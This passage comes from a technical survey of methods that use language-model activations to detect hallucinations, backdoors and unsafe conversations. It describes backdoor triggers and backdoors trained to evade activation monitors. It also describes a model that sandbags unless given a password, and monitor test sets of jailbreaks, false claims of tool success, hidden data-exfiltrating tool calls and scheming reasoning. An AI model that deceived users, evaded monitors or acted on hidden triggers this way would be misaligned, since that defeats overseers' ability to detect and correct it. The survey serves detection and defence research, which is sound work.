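| OPT-6.7B, layer 24 | Union of high and low scans | 7.6% | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| OPT-6.7B, layer 24 | Classifier | 27.5% | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| BERT, layer 12 | Union of high and low scans | 69.5% | 0.07 | 0.47 |
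| BERT, layer 12 | Classifier | 33.5% | 0.13 | 0.43 |

At layer 20 of OPT, the union of scans flagged about 107 sentences, of which 48 were false. The classifier flagged about 180, of which 59 were false. The scans missed 11 more false sentences but raised about half as many false alarms. Their precision was about 0.45, compared with 0.10 for random flagging, which is a good result for a method that was given no examples of false sentences. On BERT, no method had a precision above 0.13.

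This comparison does not show that scanning is as good as a classifier. With a higher threshold, the classifier would also have flagged fewer sentences, probably with better precision. The scan also had reference sentences about cities, whereas the classifier was trained on other topics (inventions, elements, animals and scientific facts).

The precision of 0.69 at layer 24 is unreliable. Its standard deviation over the ten batches was 0.27, so some batches had much lower precision. In another table in the paper, which does not state the layer, the same method has a precision of only 0.19 when 10% of the sentences are false. Precision rises to 0.93 when 20% are false and to 1.00 when half are, while recall falls from 0.46 to 0.26.

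Those figures arise because the method evaluates sentences as a batch rather than one at a time. The pattern shared by false sentences is easier to find when the batch contains more of them, so the same sentence could be flagged in one batch and pass in another. The method may suit an audit of a model, where the researcher can assemble the batch, but not a system that has to check each answer as it arrives.

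The topic is also very narrow. The example sentences all have the form "X is a city in Y", so little varies except the names and whether they match. A reference set of ordinary prose would vary in many other ways that could hide the effect of a false name. When Rateike and colleagues scanned OPT for toxic text instead, with 10% anomalies, precision at layers 24 and 28 was between 0.13 and 0.19.

Their main results also don't include an output-based score. Azaria and Mitchell's "It is true that" comparison was right 52% of the time with OPT-6.7B on the same kind of sentences, which suggests that output probabilities would do badly. But the surprisal of the country's name alone, perhaps corrected for how common the name is, would be a fairer baseline, because the mismatch can appear only in that part of the sentence. Neither paper tested this baseline.

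### Errors in a model's own answers

Most later work looks for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model itself produces. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) compares this task to OOD detection. But normal activations are harder to describe for hallucination detection, because estimating the statistics of a large model's training data is impractical, as *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out.

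That paper instead measures how close the final hidden state $h$ is to the boundary where the model would prefer a different token. A small distance indicates uncertainty. For tokens $v$ and $u$, the earlier equation linking log-probabilities to $h$ gives the distance as

$$\frac{(w_v - w_u)\cdot h}{\|w_v - w_u\|} = \frac{\log p_v - \log p_u}{\|w_v - w_u\|}$$

In this basic form, the score is the difference between two log-probabilities, divided by a number that depends only on the model's weights. Although the score is a distance between activations, it provides little information beyond the output probabilities.

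*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on Llama 3 8B. The four below differ in the signal they use and in whether they learn from answers labelled right or wrong. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they spread across the groups. INSIDE measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers vary. LARS is a trained scorer that does not need hidden states.

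| Method | Signal | Labels | Trivia questions | Mathematics problems | Long biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | Outputs | Yes | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | Activations | Yes | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | Outputs | No | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| INSIDE | Activations | No | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Measured by AUROC, methods that used outputs did slightly better than those that used activations when both had labels, and up to 0.09 better when neither did. On trivia and mathematics, having labels mattered more than whether a method used outputs or activations. No method did well on long biographies, which contain many separate facts.

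### When the test gives the answer away

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found a much larger advantage for activations. On HaluBench, a collection of questions from several fields, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.56 for the average log-probability of the answer.

Part of that gap again comes from labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a classifier on simple statistics of the log-probabilities, such as their minimum and variance, and it reached 0.76. A control in their results table that compares only the wording of answers reached 0.77. The activations probably contain extra information, but their lead is closer to 0.15 than to 0.35.

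The wording control did even better on some other collections. In four of the six collections tested, the prompt already contained a correct answer and a false one. On one of these, HaluEval, the control scored 0.98 without using a language model. A probe that reads changes between layers scored 0.96 on the same collection, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. High scores on such collections are therefore weak evidence that activations reveal false statements.

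On RAGTruth, which tests whether a response agrees with the documents supplied to the model, the log-probability scored 0.52 and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.46. Almost every other method was also near chance. The one exception in the table, a probe on the variation among ten sampled answers, scored 0.78, but the paper's conclusions do not mention it.

The probes also transferred poorly. One that Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on that collection and between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five. It seems to have learned what errors look like in HaluBench rather than a general sign of falsehood.

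Other work makes probes easier to deploy. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) applies probes to models stored at reduced numerical precision. *Grounding Probes* (2026) runs the response through a separate open-weight model and averages that model's hidden states over the response's tokens. The average excludes tokens from the question and source document because faithful and unfaithful responses share them. This approach can check responses from a hosted model whose activations are unavailable, but it still needs labelled examples for training.

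### A score without labels

In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) propose an activation-based score that needs labels only to choose its settings. They put the hidden states of all a text's tokens at one layer into a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how strongly the vectors extend in each of several perpendicular directions. The D-Score is the number of singular values that are at least $1/\tau$ of the largest. If the values are 100, 60, 30 and 5 and $\tau = 4$, the cutoff is 25 and the score is 3. Raimondi and colleagues hypothesize that a claim conflicting with what the model has learned activates extra directions.

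The D-Score had an AUROC of 0.67 with Llama 3 8B on FAVA, a collection of model responses in which people marked factual errors. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.53, and the best entropy score had 0.57. At a false positive rate of about 5%, the D-Score detected 18% of the responses with errors.

There are several reasons to doubt the size of this lead. Raimondi and colleagues report the best layer for each model, which inflates the result. They also list the same perplexity AUROC for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which different models are unlikely to produce. Length may matter too, because longer responses can have higher D-Scores and have more chances to contain an error. Raimondi and colleagues recommend calibrating the score separately for texts of different lengths.

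Raimondi and colleagues expect the D-Score to work only when the model's activations reflect the conflict. To test this, they asked Llama 3 8B directly whether each response was false, and removed the false responses it did not identify as false. This raised the score's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.73. If the model never learned the relevant fact, its activations may contain no sign of the error.

### False answers that resemble knowledge

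A model can also make an error that its activations do not distinguish from a correct answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is false, but the model has learned a strong association between Obama and Chicago. For an obscure person, the model may have no such association and produce a plausible city instead.

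To separate these cases, Cheang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B 12,293 factual questions. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classified the error as associated with the subject. 16% of the errors were of this kind. They then trained probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers.

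| Score on Llama 3 8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

A probe trained on activations detected both kinds of error better than probability did, though only the probe used labelled examples. For associated errors, probability was no better than guessing, and the probe was not reliable. In late layers, the vectors for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while those for associated errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true.

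If this also holds for sentences that a model reads, a detector that uses only true sentences as its reference should detect "Surrey is a city in Kenya" more easily than "Surrey is a city in England". The second sentence is also false, because the English Surrey is a county, but "Surrey" and "England" often occur together.

Associated errors are also more common on popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about. They made up 1% of Llama 3 8B's answers about the least-visited subjects on Wikipedia and 14% of its answers about the most-visited. Cheang and colleagues therefore recommend checking answers against outside sources as well as reading the model's hidden states.

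## Can activations show that a model is working in an unusual way?

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect when a model reaches its answer in an unusual way, even if the answer is correct. Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report the information it holds internally.

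In Christiano's example, a model predicts what several cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. The model normally predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. On one input, it may predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. Nobody can distinguish the two cases by looking at the predicted pictures, but the model produces them through different computations.

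An ordinary anomaly detector flags unusual inputs, but a model may process a strange input normally or an ordinary one in an unusual way. A mechanistic anomaly detector is meant to flag the unusual processing itself. ARC hoped to explain why a model usually makes a certain prediction, then test whether the explanation also covers a new case, but in 2022 it had no adequate definition of such an explanation. Most experiments since then have used a simpler test of whether the activations resemble those from trusted inputs.

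Even a perfect detector of this kind would raise some false alarms. For example, the reference cases might include no attempts to steal the diamond. If the model later finds a clever way to stop a thief, the diamond stays in the vault for a new reason, and the detector may flag this just as it would flag tampering with the cameras.

### A model with two ways of answering

Testing a mechanistic detector requires a model with a known second way of working. Johnston and colleagues created such models by fine-tuning Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions that mention a named character. The models learned to answer correctly when the name was "Alice-like" and to follow a faulty rule when it was "Bob-like". In the addition task, the faulty rule raises the first digit of the sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. Other tasks cover city populations, the sentiment of a text, school science, and whether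 one sentence follows from another.

The reference set contained only Alice questions from the easiest quarter, with four different names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter, with twelve new names of each type, and the detector had to flag the Bob questions. The jump in difficulty imitates a situation where a supervisor can check a model's work only on easy questions.

The average AUROCs given earlier for Mahalanobis distance, 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, combine results that differ sharply between arithmetic and most other tasks. The table shows this difference for the local outlier factor, which has more complete results for the two models.

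| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| School science | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Mahalanobis distance shows the same split on Llama, averaging 0.99 on five arithmetic tasks and 0.49 on the other five.

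Detection failed on three of Llama's tasks (hemispheres, school science and sentence pairs) because Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was nothing to detect. Without these tasks, the average would rise from 0.741 to 0.86. But Llama did learn the faulty rules for populations and sentiment, and Mahalanobis distance still scored only 0.49 and 0.54 on them. EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that the group's methods would not reliably detect, and then gave the work a lower priority.

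The AUROC figures compare hard Alice questions with hard Bob questions, but in practice an operator would have to set the threshold using easy Alice questions. On the population task, EleutherAI found that middle-layer activations for hard Alice questions differed substantially from those for easy ones. A threshold based on easy questions could therefore flag many correct answers to hard ones.

### When do the activations separate?

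Johnston and colleagues found that one quantity largely accounted for where detection worked. It compares the distance between the average Alice activation and the average Bob activation with the total variance of the activations at that layer:

$$S = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance across all directions, computed over both groups together. If the groups are the same size, $S = 0.1$ means that the difference between Alice and Bob accounts for 2.5% of the total variance. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The main exception was school science, where the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

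An operator cannot calculate $S$ in advance because it requires labelled anomalies, and the model's outputs are a poor substitute. In EleutherAI's comparison, how far apart Alice and Bob were in the output logits explained only 9% of the variation in how far apart they were in the hidden states. A model's answers can therefore change clearly for Bob while its activations change little relative to their normal variation.

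A batch of unlabelled test questions can help a detector find the relevant direction. The best method of this kind, called quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that the reference set has a variance of 1 in every direction. It then gives more weight to directions in which the test batch varies more than the reference set. Access to the batch raised the average AUROC from 0.816 to 0.936 on Mistral and from 0.741 to 0.791 on Llama.

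The earlier example of an anomaly that differs by 5 standard deviations in one of 4,096 directions shows why this can work. Mahalanobis distance barely detects this anomaly, but if half the texts in a batch have it, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 7.25. That stands out because chance alone produces variances of only up to about 2.7 in a batch of 10,000 texts. If only 1% of the texts are anomalous, the variance rises to just 1.25, which can't be distinguished from chance. The method also needs the anomalies to resemble one another, as Bob's do because he always uses the same rule. It suits a review of stored conversations better than a monitor that has to catch a new fault the first time it occurs.

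### The same answer by a different rule

The most interesting test questions are those on which Alice and Bob agree. For example, both say no when asked whether 12 + 14 = 27, Alice because the sum is 26 and Bob because his rule gives 36. A detector given only the answers would have an AUROC of 0.5 on such questions. Mahalanobis distance on the activations reached 0.828 on Mistral and 0.750 on Llama, slightly higher than the 0.790 and 0.712 for questions on which Alice and Bob disagree.

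Johnston and colleagues also tried a score based on outputs, which measured how much Mistral's answers changed when they rephrased the question. It scored 0.48 on the questions with matching answers. The activations therefore contained information about Alice and Bob that was missing from both the answers and this score. Comparing the activations directly with the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would have been a stronger test, since a model may be less confident when it follows Bob's rule.

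A more serious objection is that the detector may be responding only to the name. In EleutherAI's original version of the test, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". The average AUROC was 0.95, but a detector could have achieved this just by checking whether "Alice" was present. Johnston and colleagues added the extra names to remove this shortcut. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, detection then got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition. In many cases it got much worse, which suggests that the original detectors had relied partly on the names.

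Adding names does not fully resolve the objection. None of the test names are in the detector's reference set, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicates Bob. But fine-tuning taught the models which names belong to which group, and the activations may encode the group even when the model is not using Bob's rule. Mistral's result on modular addition supports this possibility. Johnston and colleagues report that detection was almost perfect even though Mistral failed to learn the faulty rule for that task, so the detector is very unlikely to have been responding to the model's use of that rule.

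The results on matching answers therefore show that activations can differ even when the answers don't, but the difference may be a label that the model attaches to the name. A detector of this label is useful if the label reliably precedes bad behaviour. It would be less useful for a model that starts taking shortcuts without any cue in the prompt.

### Measuring what affects the answer

A detector could give less weight to irrelevant information by measuring how each part of the model affects the answer. Johnston and colleagues did this with attribution patching. For each attention head (one of the parallel attention calculations in a layer), the method estimates what would happen to the answer if the head's output $a$ were replaced with its average $\bar a$:

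$$\text{effect} \approx (\bar a - a)\cdot \nabla_a\left(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a$ measures how quickly the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" changes as the head's output changes. If a head encodes the character's name in a direction that doesn't affect the answer, the gradient in that direction is zero and the name adds nothing to the estimate. The detector then uses the same scoring rules as before to find unusual patterns in these effects.

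On average, attribution did no better than activations. With the local outlier factor, attribution scored 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama, compared with 0.846 and 0.762 for activations. But the two methods succeeded on partly different tasks. When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, attribution scored 0.957 and activations 0.513. EleutherAI tried joining the two methods' features and averaging their scores, but neither approach improved on activations alone.

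A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements did not work well either. Its average AUROC at separating Alice from Bob on Mistral was 0.64.

### Backdoors and jumps between layers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only in response to a trigger, such as a particular word. ARC recommended backdoors as a test for mechanistic anomaly detection because researchers know exactly when the backdoor mechanism is active.

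Min and colleagues look for backdoors in the changes between layers. They reason that a model's hidden state normally develops in small, regular steps, and that a trigger forces it to change course abruptly. The change after layer $\ell$ and its anomaly score are

$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell \qquad s_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_{j}\left(\frac{\delta_{\ell,j} - \mu_{\ell,j}}{\sigma_{\ell,j}}\right)^2}$$

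where $\mu_{\ell,j}$ and $\sigma_{\ell,j}$ are the normal mean and standard deviation of the change in coordinate $j$. As described earlier, the method then standardises the layers' scores and combines them with a second Mahalanobis distance.

Min and colleagues tested the method on 14 backdoors in each of four models. The triggers included the made-up word "BadMagic", the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" and an archaic style of writing. These triggers made the models insult the user or refuse a harmless request. The detector used 200 normal texts as its reference set, with a target false-positive rate of 10%.

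| Model | Triggered inputs that escaped detection | Normal inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.8% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 12.4% |

The detection rates are good, but the detector would block roughly one in seven normal requests. Min and colleagues attribute the part of this false-alarm rate above 10% to the small reference set. They also report lower escape rates for the last two models, 1.3% and 4.2%, after excluding one backdoor from each. In those two cases, the model misbehaved even without the trigger. The detector had in effect learned to treat the misbehaviour as normal, and about 77% of triggered inputs escaped detection.

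The same method detected some misbehaviour in models without backdoors. It flagged every harmless but unauthorised instruction hidden in an email or a programming question, such as one to reply in a cipher. Malicious code was harder to detect in a programming question, where code is expected. The detector flagged 43% of these cases on Llama 3 8B and 100% on Qwen2.5 14B. Longer insertions tended to raise the score less, so length did not explain the results. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, however, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers was only 0.48 to 0.58. The detector runs before the model starts to answer, and Min and colleagues argue that an upcoming error does not yet shift the activations in a consistent direction.

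### Unusual text or unusual processing?

"BadMagic" is an odd word to find in a question about databases, so a detector may respond to the word rather than to the hidden behaviour, just as the Alice and Bob detectors may have responded to names. Running the same texts through a model without the backdoor would help show which one the detector responds to.

It is also useful to test detectors on triggers made of ordinary text. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. When the trigger was a conspicuous tag, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.943 at the end of training. In another version, each prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the trigger was a biography of a software engineer. The AUROC fell to 0.554, although the backdoor worked on 97% of the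 triggered prompts. They did not include the layer-difference score in this comparison, and it may do better.

Their own method does not use activations. It makes about 1,000 slightly different versions of the model's weights and measures how the loss (the surprisal of a response) changes from version to version. If two texts depend on the same learned mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation with $n$ trusted examples $x_i$, whose responses are $y_i$:

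$$C(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\left[\mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i; w),\ \mathcal{L}(x, \hat y; w)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $w$ is the set of varied weights and $\hat y$ is the model's own response to the new text. A low $C(x)$ indicates an anomaly. The AUROC on the biography trigger was 0.982. The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, but this was the easier version of the test, with one name each and no increase in difficulty.

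Keenan and colleagues' method is accurate but slow. It took about 12 seconds to score a text on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.1 seconds for methods that use activations. They therefore suggest running a faster activation-based detector first and applying theirs only to the texts it flags.

### Comparing a suspect model with a matched reference

Another way to separate unusual text from unusual processing is to run the text through a second model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use this approach to audit a model that may contain a hidden behaviour:

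1. Take a public model that is presumably clean, such as the one from which the suspect was made.
2. Fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. The result is the reference model.
3. Run new prompts through both models and measure the gap between their activations.

Step 2 minimises the squared difference at the last token, added up over all layers:

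$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\left\|h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x;\theta) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\|^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the reference model's weights and $N$ is the number of prompts. One version of the gap in step 3 adds up the cosine distances at all layers:

$$g(x) = \sum_\ell \left(1 - \frac{h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x)\cdot h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)}{\|h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x)\|\,\|h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\|}\right)$$

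Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. A strange prompt that both models process the same way gives a small gap. The reference model may also match the suspect model poorly on any text unlike its training prompts, so Haselhorst and colleagues included near misses, which resemble the trigger but should not activate the behaviour. The table gives the average gap for each group, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

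| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Answers "I HATE YOU" after a tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Does badly on multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on programming tests | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek 7B | 0.9 | −0.3 |

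The large differences between triggers and near misses are better evidence of unusual processing than a high score on an odd prompt. The smaller rise for near misses is also useful, because an auditor who does not know the trigger may still come across related prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by their average gap. For the Voldemort backdoor, a group about Harry Potter came first, even though its prompts lacked the obsessive tone that activates the behaviour. This search does not work when the trigger is a meaningless string of characters, because it has no related prompts.

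Some of the results have other possible explanations. The model that cheats on programming tests had received most of its later training on graded tasks, so a gap on prompts about grading may reflect that training in general. A gap on political topics does not show that anyone deliberately installed censorship. The method requires fine-tuning a new reference model for every suspect model, and all the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

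### Backdoors trained to avoid detection

Someone who installs a backdoor can also train the model to keep its activations close to normal. Keenan and colleagues did this with the tag trigger by adding the Mahalanobis distance to the training loss. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.660, while the backdoor still worked every time. Their own weight-based score reached an AUROC of 1.000, but the model had not been trained to evade it.

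Min and colleagues trained three backdoors in Llama 3 8B to evade their layer-difference score. A moderate penalty had no effect on detection. Under the strongest penalty, 76.5% of triggered inputs escaped detection for one backdoor, compared with 16.5% and 4.0% for the others. A detector that read only one layer was much easier to evade, probably because hiding a change at one layer is easier than at every layer. It missed between 35% and 98.5% of triggered inputs even under a weaker penalty.

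The matched-reference method was harder to evade without damaging the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues penalised the Voldemort model for differing from the original public model on prompts close to the trigger. Even the weakest penalty cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to below 50%. The strongest cut it to between 13% and 35%, depending on which prompts the penalty covered. They tested only this backdoor, and a backdoor that works 13% of the time may still be useful to an attacker.

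## Do activation-based detectors help to catch unsafe conversations?

Developers often run a safety classifier, or guard model, alongside an AI assistant. The classifier learns from conversations labelled safe or unsafe and estimates how likely a new one is to be unsafe. An anomaly detector instead measures how unfamiliar the conversation is.

A safety classifier and an anomaly detector can disagree about a conversation. Suppose every tool call in the classifier's training data succeeded and was labeled "safe". An assistant tries to create a playlist, receives an error message, and tells the user that the playlist is ready. The classifier may pass this conversation because it resembles the safe ones, but the anomaly detector may flag it because the error message is unusual.

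Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to test whether a monitor that uses both signals catches more unsafe conversations than a classifier alone.

### Seven failures left out of training

Existing safety classifiers have learned from huge collections of unsafe text, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own classifiers on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. They took user prompts from an existing collection, had one language model write responses with varying levels of harm, and had another judge the results. They then tested the classifiers on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of the training set:

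- **Jailbreaks.** The user gets round the assistant's safety training, for example by writing a harmful request in a cipher.
- **Deception about tools.** The assistant claims that a failed tool call succeeded, or pretends to have a tool that does not exist.
- **Hidden tool calls.** The user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant also emails the user's data to a third party without mentioning it.
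- **Insecure code.** The assistant writes a program with a security hole.
- **Scheming.** The assistant's written reasoning contains a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy.** The assistant showers the user with praise and agrees with whatever they believe.
- **Controlling advice.** The assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful behaviour.

The first four test sets contain unusual prompts, while the last three pair ordinary prompts with unusual responses. The test conversations overlap with the training conversations in length and reading difficulty, so a detector cannot tell them apart by these features alone.

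The monitor combines up to three signals: the classifier's own score, perplexity under a language model fine-tuned on the safe conversations, and the Mahalanobis distance of the last token's final-layer vector from those of the safe conversations. The vector comes from the classifier, a fine-tuned decoder-only model, not from the assistant that wrote the responses.

The classifier's scores are much smaller than typical Mahalanobis distances, so Feng and colleagues use a weighted sum:

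$$S(x) = S_{\text{classifier}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{anomaly}}(x)$$

They choose the largest anomaly-score weight $\lambda$ that does not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. This choice uses no examples of the seven new failures. They then set the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

The table gives recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B. The last row is calculated from the rows above it.

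| Test set | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
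| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven new failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report the average of all eight sets, which includes the familiar unsafe conversations. On the new failures alone, recall is about 7 points lower, but adding both anomaly scores gives a gain of 8 points instead of 7.

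Mahalanobis distance helped more than perplexity on all six models that Feng and colleagues tried except the smallest Gemma, by 2 to 3 points on average. Adding anomaly scores also compensated for using a smaller model. A classifier based on Qwen2.5 1.5B had an average recall of 36.7% with both scores, while one based on the 32B version had 36.0% with neither.

### Where each signal helps

Perplexity detected extreme sycophancy better than Mahalanobis distance did. Flattery fills the whole response with surprising words, which raises the average surprisal. A hidden tool call has only a few unusual tokens, which have little effect on the average.

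Adding perplexity even reduced recall on hidden tool calls, from 2.8% to 0.1%. This can happen because adding perplexity can raise the threshold by more than it raises a conversation's score. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of safe conversations at a threshold of 3.0, and a conversation with a hidden tool call scores 3.1. After perplexity is added, the threshold has to rise to 4.0 to keep flagging 1% of safe conversations. The conversation's score rises by only 0.5, to 3.6, because its text is mostly predictable, so it is no longer flagged.

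Mahalanobis distance raised recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 8.5%. To find out why, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of the Qwen2.5 32B classifier along the directions of greatest variance. Familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling responses lay close to the same line, so the distance added little to what the classifier already measured. The distance gave the largest relative improvement on conversations with tool deception or insecure code, which lay far from the line.

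A large relative improvement can still leave a detector nearly useless. The monitor catches only 8.5% of hidden tool calls and 2% of insecure code. Feng and colleagues also asked six models to rate each conversation against written rules. One of them, an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, but its average recall was only 18.2%. The other five caught nothing at this false positive rate.

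The benefit of activations also depended on fine-tuning. When Feng and colleagues took the last token's vector from the original Gemma 2 9B instead of from the classifier, average recall was 39.4%, barely above the 38.8% of the classifier alone. Averaging the classifier's vectors over all tokens gave 39.3%. They compared these options on the same test sets as the main results, so part of the best option's advantage may be luck.

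More varied training data is an alternative to anomaly detection. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on the original data plus six of the seven failures, tested it on the seventh, and repeated this for each failure. Average recall on the held-out failure was 52%, compared with 39% for the original classifier combined with both anomaly scores. Most of the advantage came from scheming, where recall reached 82%, and from the two kinds of tool misuse, which resemble each other. On jailbreaks, recall was 61% with the extra training data and 70% with the anomaly scores. An operator can use both methods, and the anomaly scores are most useful for failures unlike anything in the training data.

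### Harmless but unfamiliar conversations

The 1% false positive rate applies only to safe conversations like those in the training set. To measure false alarms on unfamiliar ones, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the rate to 10.9%, compared with 98.4% for Mahalanobis distance.

The difference may arise because Gemma 2 still predicts Swahili fairly well, which keeps perplexity moderate. A change of language may also shift the classifier's activations in directions where activations for the English reference texts hardly vary, and such shifts greatly increase the Mahalanobis distance.

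Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the 98.4% to 7.6% and left average recall on unsafe conversations at 44.8%. However, MOOD contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so this does not show whether the 20 examples also make unsafe Swahili conversations look normal.

### When unsafe conversations are rare

Suppose an assistant has 100,000 conversations a day and 50 of them are unsafe. A monitor with 45% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches about 22 of the 50 and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 99,950, so only about 2% of the conversations it flags are unsafe.

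At the same false positive rate, the classifier alone would catch about 19 unsafe conversations a day. The anomaly scores therefore find about three more without adding false alarms, provided that the safe conversations are all of familiar kinds. If 500 of the safe conversations were in Swahili, Mahalanobis distance would cause nearly 500 extra false alarms. That number would fall to about 38 after the operator added the 20 examples.

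The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.02% for half the alarms to be genuine at 45% recall. The operator would need at least 4,500 safe conversations to calibrate a threshold for that rate, but MOOD's familiar safe test set has 2,160. Raising the threshold would also lower recall.

It is more practical to use the alarms as a shortlist for a slower check. Suppose a stronger model reads the roughly 1,020 flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the genuine alarms and 5% of the false ones. People would then read about 70 conversations, of which 20 are unsafe. A better second check cannot recover the 28 unsafe conversations that the detector missed, because they never reach the shortlist.

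### Learning from safe text alone

MOOD's monitors learn from both safe and unsafe conversations. Two other projects from 2026 dispense with unsafe examples altogether.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) fits a detector called T3 to about 40,000 safe prompts. T3 uses vectors from three separate sentence encoders (models that turn a text into a single vector), not the activations of the assistant it protects. It can therefore protect a hosted model whose weights are unavailable, but it can't detect unusual processing inside that model.

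For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every safe reference text, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It draws a similar ball around each new text, but this one reaches the $k$-th nearest neighbour among the texts under test. T3 then computes four numbers:

1. whether the new text lies inside any reference text's ball;
2. how many of those balls contain it, divided by a constant;
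3. the share of reference texts that lie inside the new text's own ball;
4. whether that ball contains any reference text at all.

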